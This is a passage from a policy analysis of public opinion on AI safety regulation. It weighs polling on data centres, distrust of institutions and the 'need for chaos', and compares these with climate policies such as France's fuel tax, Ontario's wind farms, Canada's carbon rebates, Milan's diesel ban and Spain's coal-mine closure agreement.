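Much of the opposition to data centres also depends on terms that have nothing to do with AI safety. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) described a centre that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. Of 2,202 registered voters, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. ARI was promoting a "Data Center Bill of Rights" at the time, so it had reason to test conditions that people would like. But the AI Policy Institute also found that support for a local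 ban fell from 57% to 38% when it offered guardrails on the AI itself and help for displaced workers. Campaigners who hope to turn anger at data centres into support for limits on computing power may therefore lose many of their allies once developers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need.

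## Does distrust of institutions weaken support for AI rules?

Voters may accept the cost of a safety measure but distrust the people who would write and enforce it. The nothing-to-protect hypothesis predicts that such distrust lowers support for any AI rule. Distrust might instead shift support from one rule-maker to another, such as from Congress to a panel of independent experts, and legislators can respond by choosing a different regulator. Or distrust might make people want the whole system to collapse. A measure meant to protect that system would then appeal to them less, and changing the regulator would not win their support.

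### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Distrust of institutions and worry about AI are both majority views in the United States. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March and found that 57% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. In the same poll, 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me", up from 34% in 2002. NBC published only the totals, so it is unclear how much the two groups overlap.

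The 57% is also partly due to the question, which offered no middle answer. In a May survey that offered one, 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither (Verasight, *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026).

The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 gives a better idea of how many people distrust the government on AI but still want it to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Since about 80% wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, at least 47% of adults (67 + 80 − 100) must have held both views, which is at least 70% of those who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

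Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly and wanted the government to write new regulations. If people distrust the government because it does too little about AI, their distrust may be a reason to want more rules.

In a January poll by Fox News (2026), 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A month earlier, only about one in ten voters had said that nobody should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least five in six of the voters without confidence still wanted someone to regulate it.

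The level of confidence has hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but it may well come from different people now. In January 2026, the few groups with majority confidence included supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%) and Republican men (55%). Many of them probably had less confidence in the Biden administration.

The best sign that distrust might reduce support for AI rules comes from independents. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 64% of them had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. But in October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 56% of independents wanted more regulation, compared with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Independents seem to dislike AI as much as anyone but to be the least eager for rules. Their distrust of both parties could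 explain this, but so could a lack of interest in politics, and most of them still wanted more regulation.

None of these questions mentioned a cost to the respondent, and neither did the one on which Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no difference. Distrust may matter only when people have to pay, as with carbon taxes.

### Who should oversee AI?

Voters have no settled view of which party would handle AI better. In the NBC poll, 19% chose the Democrats, 20% chose the Republicans and 24% thought the parties were about the same. The most common answer, at 33%, was that neither was good. Only 12% said that about the economy. The difference may be because the parties had less of a record on AI to judge.

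When Fox News asked in April which party would do better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so nearly everyone can name a party if pressed. But these preferences are not stable. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage.

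Voters are also divided over which institution should be in charge. In the December poll that Balara describes, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Men and older voters leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the industry. A voter who prefers the industry to Congress still counts as wanting oversight, but may get much weaker rules.

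Fox's list did not include independent experts. When Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three regulators they would trust most, experts outside both government and the AI industry came first:

- Independent experts: 48%
- A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- An international organisation: 21%
- None of those listed: 17%

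The "independent experts" option sounds appealing, but it leaves out who would appoint and pay them and whether they could stop a company from releasing a model. A federal agency sounds worse partly because people already know what federal agencies are like.

The most detailed American study of the subject is *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND. The researchers surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. They first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher.

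The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an actual arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, even though 72% of the whole sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

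Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. It could equally express distrust, since the question was about trust and respondents who chose it had rejected every institution listed. The wording also doesn't separate running an AI system from regulating one, so a person who wants companies to operate AI under strict federal supervision had no suitable answer.

The researchers used a regression to estimate the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above", holding the other factors constant. Each additional point in people's rating of the importance of oversight raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by 23% and the US government by 12%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by 9%. People who care more about oversight are therefore more willing to name a public body they would trust with it.

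People in households earning $50,000 or more had between two and three times the odds of choosing either kind of partnership, compared with those earning under $25,000, but were not significantly more or less likely to choose the US government. The partnerships were the most popular choices overall but appealed least to poor people, who more often chose nothing on the list. Some of them may have had no opinion, as the higher rate of non-answers among poorer people in Quinnipiac's polls suggests.

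Men's odds of choosing private firms or a public-private partnership were about 2.6 times women's. Older generations' odds of choosing private firms were roughly four to eight times those of Generation Z, which is hard to reconcile with the young voters in the Fox poll who wanted the industry to oversee itself. The different questions may explain the discrepancy, or many people may not have thought about the matter and answer almost arbitrarily.

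### The wish to tear it all down

Some people's discontent goes beyond any particular government or agency. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe a "need for chaos", a wish to start afresh by destroying the established order. In their account, it develops when people who crave status and are willing to dominate others feel pushed to the margins of society. They do not regard it as a fixed trait.

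The researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree, from 1 to 7, with seven statements. One is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things", and another is that society should be burned to the ground. They average the answers and convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. Most people firmly reject these statements. In a varied sample of 1,004 American adults, the average was 0.17, which is equivalent to answering 2 out of 7 to every statement.

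Petersen and colleagues studied high scorers in eight American surveys with 10,921 participants in total. High scorers were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of both parties, including their own. They tended to feel lonely and to place themselves low on the social ladder. Among the several complaints about status that the researchers compared, the best predictor of a high score was the feeling that someone was taking away one's deserved place in society.

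Differences by race and sex were small. The average was 0.22 for white women, 0.25 for white men, 0.28 for Black women and 0.30 for Black men. Black respondents reported more threats to their status, but white men who felt threatened reacted more strongly than other groups.

These findings fit the nothing-to-protect hypothesis only loosely, because the need for chaos has more to do with losing status than with having little. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues) cites earlier evidence that this need is more common among people with middle incomes than among the poor. If that is right, professionals who lose their position to AI could become more destructive than people who never had much.

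Arceneaux and colleagues surveyed 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019, and grouped them statistically by the similarity of their answers. The last two columns of the table show each group's average agreement with two of the statements, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | "Just let them all burn" (of institutions) | "Destroying beautiful things" |
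|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Medium chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| High chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The "rebuilders" want to replace institutions but take no pleasure in destruction. Their average response is just above the neutral point of 4 even on the statement about letting institutions burn. Only the high-chaos group, about one American in 20, clearly agrees with the most extreme statements. Men, young people and people without a degree were more likely to be rebuilders or in the high-chaos group.

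Much larger figures have circulated. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts the share of Americans who desire chaos at about 15%, which matches the combined share of the rebuilders and the high-chaos group. An early version of the research, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, reported that up to 40% of Americans had such motives to some degree. According to Elwood (2021), *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*, that figure includes people who merely did not disagree with a statement.

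Even 5% may be too high, because careless answers can make rare attitudes look more common than they are. Someone who ticks boxes at random has a three in seven chance of agreeing with any of these statements. If 10% of a sample did this, about 4% of the sample would appear to want society burned to the ground even if nobody did. *Careless Responding*, a paper on research methods, explains that failing to remove these respondents often inflates findings or creates false ones.

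Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set aside the medium-chaos group for this reason. Its members tended to choose the midpoint on other questions too, and those in the US and the UK were prone to admit that they do not take surveys seriously. The high-chaos group's consistent sixes would not result from random answers, but they would result from ticking "agree" for every statement.

Petersen and colleagues tried to catch such people by adding two statements that express the opposite view, and the distribution of scores was much the same. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a person who answers 6 to all nine statements would still score about 0.69 out of 1, far above the average.

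Researchers disagree in a similar way about how many Americans support political violence. Clayton Nall, a political scientist, says in UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* that the true figure is probably closer to 7%, and that people who endorse violence when asked a vague question are unlikely to support specific acts.

Neither Petersen and colleagues nor Arceneaux and colleagues asked about AI, so one can only guess what chaos-seekers think of AI rules. They might welcome a technology that could overturn the social order, or hate one that makes powerful people more powerful. American rebuilders are more sceptical of free markets than the low-chaos group, which suggests they might favour restricting AI companies, but they also rate themselves as less likely to vote.

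If the high-chaos share is really 5% or less, this group is unlikely to determine whether an AI rule has majority support. It matters more as a source of danger, because safety measures exist partly to guard against the few people who might use AI to cause mass harm, and someone who wants destruction for its own sake could attempt this without majority support.

### AI instead of politicians

Distrust of politicians could also make AI more attractive as a decision-maker. An AI system doesn't depend on donors or run for re-election, so a disillusioned voter might prefer its decisions to those of a legislature. Such a voter could then oppose AI safety measures because they hold back an alternative to politicians.

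The polls offer only indirect evidence on this, and most of it suggests otherwise. Independents, who have the weakest ties to politicians, were among the most negative groups about AI in Fox's April poll. Navigator Research found that 23% of people anxious about their own finances or the national economy were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 44% of people who were economically confident. Many discontented people seem to see AI as another thing powerful people are doing to them. People would also have to build and run any AI system that governs, and few Americans think the people leading AI development represent them.

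On the other hand, voters in the December Fox poll were more than twice as likely to choose the tech industry to oversee AI as they were to choose the president. That preference is about who should regulate AI, not whether AI should govern people. A better test would be to ask people whether an official or an AI system should make a specific decision, such as who qualifies for disability benefits. The pollster could then compare the answers of people who trust politicians with those of people who don't.

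### Designing around distrust

If distrust mainly changes which rule-maker people support, a government could keep the rule and give some of the work to a body that people trust more. Independent testers are the obvious candidates, given Navigator's results. But people may not see an auditor as independent if an AI company chooses and pays it. Without legal authority, an outside tester can also only recommend stopping a dangerous model, so people who distrust the government would still have to trust it to act on the tester's findings.

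Courts might supply that authority, though many people distrust them too. In the NBC poll, only 22% of voters had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the Supreme Court, down from 52% in December 2000. Yet 54% approved of its recent ruling against most of President Trump's tariffs. People can evidently welcome a decision from an institution they don't much trust if they like the result, but safety measures require them to accept decisions that cost them something.

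Rose recommends citizens' assemblies, which could appeal to people who distrust both officials and experts. But neither Navigator nor Sargent and colleagues offered assemblies or courts as an option, and people who said they trusted such a body might still reject its decisions.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the closest thing to a test of acceptance, it made little difference whether governments or firms wrote the rules. Taking rule-writing away from government might also lose the support of people who trust government. Independent experts could win more support than firms, but the experiment did not include them.

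A more useful experiment would give everyone the same description of a 90-day wait between models and its monthly cost, but randomly vary who decides whether to extend the wait. The options could be a federal agency, a panel of independent experts, a court and a citizens' assembly. The researchers would then tell respondents that the body had extended the wait and ask whether they accepted the decision. If the new bodies raised acceptance among distrustful people without lowering it among others, there would be a good case for using them. The sample would need plenty of poor respondents, because in the RAND survey the partnerships appealed mainly to better-off people.

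## Why did some climate policies lose the people asked to pay for them?

Nobody has yet tested how distrustful people react when an AI safety measure costs them money. Climate policies offer a similar case, because they impose costs now to reduce a danger that most people take seriously. Some of them failed politically. In France, protesters forced the government to freeze a fuel tax. In the Canadian province of Ontario, voters living near wind turbines turned against the government, although most people in the province liked wind power.

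### The French fuel tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 the rate was €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) estimates that a tax of €50 per tonne adds about 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13 cents to a litre of diesel. By that estimate, someone driving a typical diesel car 15,000 kilometres a year paid about €120 in carbon tax in 2018, and would have paid roughly €110 a year more by 2022.

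A Parisian could avoid most of this by taking the metro to work, but a commuter in a village without a bus could not. Poorer households also spend a larger share of their income on fuel and heating, though richer households spend more in total. Most of the revenue from the rising tax went into the general budget rather than back to households. People paying more for fuel could also see that the same government had cut taxes for the rich. In January 2018, it had replaced the tax on fortunes above €1.3 million with a narrower tax on property and introduced a flat 30% tax on most investment income.

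In November 2018, after a huge petition against fuel prices, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow high-visibility vests occupied roundabouts and toll booths and marched in Paris on Saturdays. They complained about the cost of living and about France's elites and institutions. By the end of the year the government had frozen the fuel tax.

### Why correct information changed few minds

Many economists thought the public would accept a carbon tax if the revenue was paid back to them. In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre put this idea to 3,002 French people, chosen to resemble the population. The proposal was to raise the tax by €50 per tonne and return all the revenue equally, giving each adult €110 a year. Because the rich burn more fuel, equal payments would leave most poorer households better off. Only 10% of respondents approved, and 70% were opposed.

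Most respondents misjudged what the policy would do to their own finances. Douenne and Fabre calculated from official data on household spending that 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain, while 22% expected no difference and 64% expected to lose. Only 17% thought the policy would be effective against pollution and climate change, and only 19% thought it would benefit the poorest.

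These calculations leave out the inconvenience of driving less or turning down the heating, so some people who would gain money might still feel worse off. But even on the extreme assumption that nobody would cut their energy use, 77% of respondents underestimated their gain.

The researchers then told a random two thirds of the sample whether a household like theirs would win or lose, based on its heating, home size and driving, and said that such forecasts were right five times out of six. Among people who had expected to lose but were told they would probably win, 12% switched to expecting a gain. Douenne and Fabre's *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* shows that another 18% switched to expecting no difference and 70% still expected to lose.

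Some of the 70% may have been right, since one forecast in six was wrong. But even if every wrong forecast of a gain had been for a pessimist, only about 28% of the pessimists would have lost out. The result was much the same among people with large gains or losses, for whom the forecasts were almost always correct.

People accepted bad news far more readily than good news. About 82% of those who had expected to win believed it when they were told they would probably lose. That group contained only about 33 people, so the true figure could be as low as 65%, which is still far above the 12% who believed good news.

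### How distrust can turn a gain into a loss

One explanation is that people didn't trust the source. The survey introduced the policy as something the government was studying, so respondents may have suspected the researchers of trying to sell it to them. Distrust can explain why people ignored good news but accepted bad news, since a shopper who distrusts a salesman will still believe him when he admits that the car has a fault.

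People who do the arithmetic correctly can also expect a loss if they distrust the government. A couple who would pay €180 more a year for fuel and heating and receive €220 back, which is close to the French average in the study, would gain €40. But they are certain to face the higher prices and may doubt that the payment will arrive. If they think its chance of arriving is less than about 82% (180/220), they should expect to lose money. In an American survey that Douenne and Fabre cite, 51% of people did not trust the government to pay such a dividend.

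Doubts about the payment are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On average, respondents expected to lose the equivalent of about €140 a year for a typical household. The couple would expect that loss only if they thought the payment had less than a one-in-five chance of arriving. Many respondents probably also overestimated their extra spending.

Respondents who already approved of the tax also corrected their mistakes more often than those who opposed it. Members of the yellow vest movement were 17 percentage points less likely to correct theirs than people who opposed the movement. This fits motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they prefer. In the abstract of *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version of the study, Douenne and Fabre say only that the results are consistent with distrust,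 uncertainty or motivated reasoning. Their experiment can't separate the three.

This pessimism had a large effect on support. Douenne and Fabre offered people variants of the policy that paid only those below a certain income. Someone at the 35th percentile of income, for example, was equally likely to see a variant that paid the poorest 30%, which excluded them, or one that paid the poorest 40%, which included them. By comparing such people, the researchers estimated that believing they would not lose from the policy raised people's acceptance of it by about 50 percentage points. Using randomly assigned information about the tax's effectiveness, they also found that believing the tax was effective raised acceptance by about 40 to 50 points. "Acceptance" here includes people who said they didn't know, so it is weaker than approval.

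Douenne and Fabre calculate that approval would reach about 90% if everyone knew the policy's true effects. That is probably optimistic, since the estimate comes from comparing people who held favourable beliefs about the policy with people who did not, and some may have held those beliefs because they already liked the tax. BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies* reports that around 70% of respondents rejected the tax whether the payments went to everyone or only to people with low incomes.

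The timing of the survey matters too. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre note that about half of French people accepted an unspecified rise in the carbon tax when other researchers asked before or after the protests. They suggest that unfair reforms in the past can make people pessimistic about fair ones later. If so, the French government's earlier decisions about fuel and wealth taxes may have reduced support for a policy that would have left most people better off.

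### Three beliefs in 20 countries

France in early 2019 was an extreme case, but the same beliefs matter elsewhere. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. In every country, at least three quarters of respondents called climate change an important problem, but they agreed much less about what to do. In high-income countries, 58% supported green infrastructure, 43% a ban on combustion-engine cars and 37% a carbon tax with equal cash payments.

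The researchers asked what people thought each policy would do, and then calculated how much of the variation in support each answer could explain:

- Whether the policies would reduce emissions and pollution: 24%
- Whether the respondent's own household would lose: 15%
- Whether people on low incomes would lose: 8%
- Whether the respondent trusted the government: 1.6%

Together with other beliefs and personal characteristics, these answers explained 70% of the variation. Personal characteristics alone, such as income, education, politics and car use, explained only 17%, and about half of that came from differences between countries. Worry about climate change added little to the explanation once people's views of the policies were included, perhaps because most people were already worried.

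These percentages do not prove that the beliefs came first. Someone who dislikes a tax may call it useless or unfair to justify the dislike. The correlation between calling a policy fair and supporting it was 0.89, so high that respondents may have treated the two questions as nearly the same. To check whether people were answering sincerely, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues paid some of 1,000 additional American respondents for accurate answers about the policies. The links between beliefs and support barely changed, which suggests that people meant what they said, but people who dislike a policy can come to sincerely believe that it is useless or unfair.

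An experiment within the survey gives better evidence. Some respondents watched a five-minute video that explained how the three policies work, what they cost and who gains. The video raised support for the carbon tax by an average of 27%, which would be about ten percentage points from a base of 37%. The effect was statistically significant in every country except Mexico. The share who thought low-income people would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%. A different video, about the damage climate change will do, made people more worried but hardly affected their support for policies.

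The video worked in France too, where Douenne and Fabre's forecasts had mostly failed to persuade people two years earlier. An explanation may persuade people better than a bare statement that they will gain, or French people may have been less angry by 2021. The researchers measured support soon after the video, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of hostile campaigning.

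### Fairness, income and trust compared

A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets covering 119,465 people in 33 countries and examined 15 possible influences on support for climate taxes and laws. The table gives the most relevant correlations, along with some narrower measures of fairness and trust.

| Characteristic or belief | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| Thinks the policy is fair | 0.65 |
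| – fair in how it treats different groups | 0.73 |
| – fair "for me" | 0.17 |
| Thinks the policy is effective | 0.54 |
| Is concerned about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trusts institutions | 0.23 |
| – the bodies that carry out policy, such as courts and civil servants | 0.43 |
| – political institutions, such as parties and the government | 0.21 |
| Is politically right-wing | −0.18 |
| Has more education | 0.13 |
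| Is older | −0.07 |
| Has a higher income | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If each item were a yes-or-no question that split people in half, and half of all people supported the policy, the correlation would equal the gap in support between the two halves. People who thought a policy fair would then be 65 percentage points more likely to support it than people who did not, while richer people would be only four points more likely to than poorer people.

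The weak result for fairness "for me" can be consistent with the large effect of expecting a personal loss, because these are different judgements. Someone can expect to lose money and still think that they ought to pay.

Support correlated more strongly with perceived fairness and effectiveness for regulations such as bans (0.78 and 0.73) than for taxes and other economic measures (0.57 and 0.49). The pooled results may therefore not just reflect a dislike of taxes, although Fairbrother (2022) points out in *Public opinion about climate policies* that researchers have studied carbon taxes more than any other climate policy. Most AI safety measures are regulations, so if the comparison carries over, support for them may also depend heavily on whether people see them as fair and effective.

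Trust matters more than income, but less than people's opinion of the policy itself. The 0.23 for trust is a raw correlation, so it already includes any effect that distrust has by making people pessimistic about the policy. In the 20-country survey, the share for trust was only 1.6%, partly because the calculation attributes some of that effect to the pessimistic beliefs. The link with trust was much weaker in Europe, at 0.19, than in the samples from Asia and Oceania, at about 0.55, which is surprising given the yellow vest protests in France.

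Trust may also affect which policies governments propose. Douenne and Fabre cite Rafaty's finding that climate policies are more ambitious where trust is higher. A government that expects protests may never propose a costly policy, and surveys about actual proposals would not measure that effect.

This gives the nothing-to-protect hypothesis modest support. Distrustful people are less willing to back costly climate policies, but the correlation is only 0.23, so many still back them. At that correlation, if half the public supported a policy and half trusted institutions, about 38% of the distrustful would be in favour. The higher correlation for courts and civil servants suggests that it matters who carries out a policy, although people who trust officials may differ in other ways.

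### Wind farms in Ontario

A policy can also fail even when most people think it is good. In 2009, Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which promised wind developers long-term contracts and took away local communities' power to refuse wind projects. In a poll the following year, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but more than 50 local groups organised against it.

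In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2015) compared voting in areas of Ontario with and without wind turbines. Such comparisons usually mislead, because governments tend to put unpopular projects where resistance is weak. But here private companies chose the sites, mainly for their wind, and communities had no say, so Stokes could treat wind speed as close to random.

In areas with a built or proposed wind turbine, the Liberal vote in the 2011 provincial election was 4–10% lower than in similar areas without one. The effect reached about three kilometres from the turbines. Most of it came from people who switched parties rather than from new voters. These people hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, so they knew whom to blame.

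Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost 6,050 votes because of the turbines, out of more than four million cast. But the party fell one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed rural anger about wind power. The government then effectively stopped approving new turbines. A small minority had changed a policy that nearly everyone else supported, because its members cared enough to base their votes on it and lived close together.

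They objected to some real harms and some doubtful ones. People who live near turbines have to see and hear them, and many fear that their homes will lose value. Some also feared for their health, although Stokes notes that peer-reviewed research does not support this. Losing the right to refuse turbines may have added to the anger, but Stokes could not measure how much because no Ontario community kept that right.

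Politicians who support wind farms do not always lose votes. Researchers have found that 100 megawatts of new wind power in the United States raised the Democratic vote by about 1.7 percentage points, and that incumbents neither gained nor lost votes on average.

In Ontario, costs that everyone shared eventually mattered as well. Electricity prices rose steeply between 2014 and 2018. Lachapelle and Kiss write that the causes were complex, but that the Liberals' energy policies took the blame in public debate, and that this helped the Conservative leader Doug Ford win the next provincial election.

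### Is poverty or disbelief the better predictor?

On the evidence so far, being poor predicts opposition to a climate policy much less well than thinking the policy unfair or useless. Income's correlation with support is only 0.04, and that figure, like the one for trust, includes indirect effects. If poverty turned people against policies by leading them to see the policies as unfair, the correlation would be higher. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that richer people were more supportive in seven of the 20 countries they studied, with no clear pattern in the rest.

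The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because a person's opinion that a policy is unfair is already an opinion of that policy, so it is bound to predict support better than their salary does. The experiments are stronger evidence because changing people's beliefs also changed their support. They show that beliefs have an effect of their own, but not that it is as large as the correlations suggest.

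Income is also a crude measure of what a policy costs someone. A poor pensioner in Lyon without a car would have gained from Douenne and Fabre's proposal, while a better-paid nurse who drives 60 kilometres to work might have lost. In the 20-country survey, people with no public transport nearby were less supportive in most countries, and regular drivers were less supportive in nearly all the rich ones. Exposure to the cost therefore matters for support, even if low income by itself makes little difference.

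Like the AI polls, the 20-country survey probably missed many of the poorest people. In the middle-income countries, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could reach only people online, who tended to be urban and middle or upper class. Across the whole survey, people with low incomes were somewhat more likely to drop out partway through, so poverty could have a larger effect than the survey measured.

Election results can also miss opposition. Stokes warns that developers who meet resistance may move their projects to places with less money and weaker community ties, where people are less able to organise. Residents there may dislike the turbines just as much, but if they don't campaign or change their votes, a government could mistake their silence for approval.

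## Did compensation win support for climate and siting policies?

Governments can offer to compensate people who oppose a policy because they expect to lose from it. Canada and Switzerland tried this with carbon taxes, Milan with a ban on old cars, and Spain with the closure of coal mines. Two economists also tested the idea on Swiss villagers who might have had to live beside nuclear waste. The results range from a gain in votes to a collapse in support.

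### Rebates that few people noticed

In 2019, Canada's federal government put a charge on fuel in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. The charge started at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the government returned the revenue to the province it came from, mostly as household rebates. The rebate depended on household size, not fuel use, so about 80% of households received more than they paid. Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax to residents since 2008. In 2019, each resident, including children, received a discount of 5.35 francs a month on health insurance.

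When four political scientists studied these two countries, no others had a carbon-pricing rebate scheme. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* reports that returning the money had not increased support, "at least not yet". In Canada, the researchers surveyed the same people up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates arrived. Support for carbon pricing in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to 32%. Support differed far more by party. At the end, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario were in favour, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

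One reason is that many people did not know about the money. Canada paid the rebate as a credit on one adult's income tax return, where it was easy to miss. Shortly afterwards, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received it. In Ontario, the average guess was $149, and the true average was $217. In Saskatchewan, the average guess was $268, and the true average was $444. In Switzerland, after more than ten years of discounts, 85% of people did not know they were getting one.

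Telling people the size of their rebate did not change their support for the policy. The researchers showed half of 605 respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate filled in. Those who saw it became more likely to think that the policy cost them money overall, and this shift was concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps an exact sum is easier to compare with an imagined cost. Someone who believes that the charge adds $500 a year to the family's bills, and then learns that the rebate is $217, may take this as proof that the family loses money.

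The Swiss reacted somewhat better. Half of 1,050 respondents were told to look up the rebate on their health insurance form, and their support for the existing tax was about 0.2 points higher than the other half's on a four-point scale. But they were no more supportive of even a small increase. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

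Canada later made its rebate easier to see. From July 2022 the government paid it every three months, by direct deposit or cheque. The charge rose to $80 a tonne, and the Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal, became prime minister on 14 March 2025 and set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, though large industrial polluters still pay for their emissions. The last rebate went out in April. The people who received more than they paid evidently did not defend the policy strongly enough to save it. But several years of high inflation had made any charge on fuel hard to defend, so Canada's experience does not prove that visible payments are useless.

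### Milan's ban on older diesels

A carbon charge costs most households a little, whereas Milan's ban on polluting cars cost some residents a lot and others nothing. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor announced Area B, which barred the most polluting cars from 72% of the city on weekdays between 7:30 and 19:30. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition and said the ban would hurt poorer people.

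Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners in the zone in January 2021. They focused on owners of diesel cars built to the European emission standard Euro 4. The ban had covered these cars since October 2019. The owners' median estimate of their loss was €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's annual income.

Diesel owners may differ politically from petrol owners, and owners of old cars from owners of newer ones. To allow for both, the researchers measured the gap in voting between diesel and petrol owners among Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the same gap among Euro 5 cars, which the ban did not affect. By this estimate, the ban made owners of Euro 4 diesels about 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega in the European election of May 2019, with a margin of error of at least about ten points. In the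 whole sample, 24% voted for Lega. The same method found no shift to Lega among owners of newer diesels, or among Euro 4 diesel owners before the mayor announced the ban, as one would expect if the ban was the cause.

These owners seem to have objected to paying so much of the cost themselves, rather than to environmental policy in general. They were as likely as other drivers to want Italy to become climate neutral, and more interested in giving money to a local clean-air group. They were also 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was mainly a job for governments and big firms.

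The city offered affected owners money towards another vehicle or public transport. Those who received it were no more likely to vote for Lega than drivers unaffected by the ban. Colantone and colleagues warn that the money may not explain this, because owners had to apply for it and the survey did not record when they were paid.

The dates make the problem worse. Applications for compensation opened just seven weeks before the election, and only low-income households could apply before the vote. About 12% of the affected owners in the sample reported incomes below €30,000, so most compensated owners were probably paid under the 2020 scheme, which opened more than a year after they voted. Some may have voted in the hope of compensation, but others may have been willing to apply because they already liked the city government. Milan is therefore good evidence that uncompensated losses drive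 voters to a policy's opponents, but weak evidence that compensation prevents this.

### Spain's agreement with the coal regions

Spain announced its compensation before people lost anything. In 2018 a new Socialist government wanted to close the country's remaining coal mines and spent six weeks negotiating with unions, mining companies and provincial governments. On 24 October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining for green industries. Mining towns would get money for new businesses and for restoring the land.

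The government set aside €250 million through 2027. About 1,677 people stood to lose their jobs, so this came to roughly €149,000 per job, though much of the money was for the towns and not the miners.

An election followed in April 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared 108 coal-mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists' share of the vote rose 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 3.1. Governing parties usually lose votes when jobs disappear. In earlier Spanish research, they lost 1.6 points in municipalities where a firm had moved work abroad. If the Socialists would have lost as much by closing the mines without an agreement, the agreement raised their vote share there by more than three points.

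Little of the money can have arrived by election day, so voters were rewarding a promise. Bolet and colleagues think the unions made people believe it. Union officials held local meetings during and after the talks to explain the terms, and coal union representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. The Socialists' extra gain was about 1.7 points larger in the mining towns of Asturias, where 31% of workers in the sector belonged to a union, than in those of León and Teruel, where about 20% did. This comparison is only suggestive, because Asturias also differs from the other two provinces in other ways.

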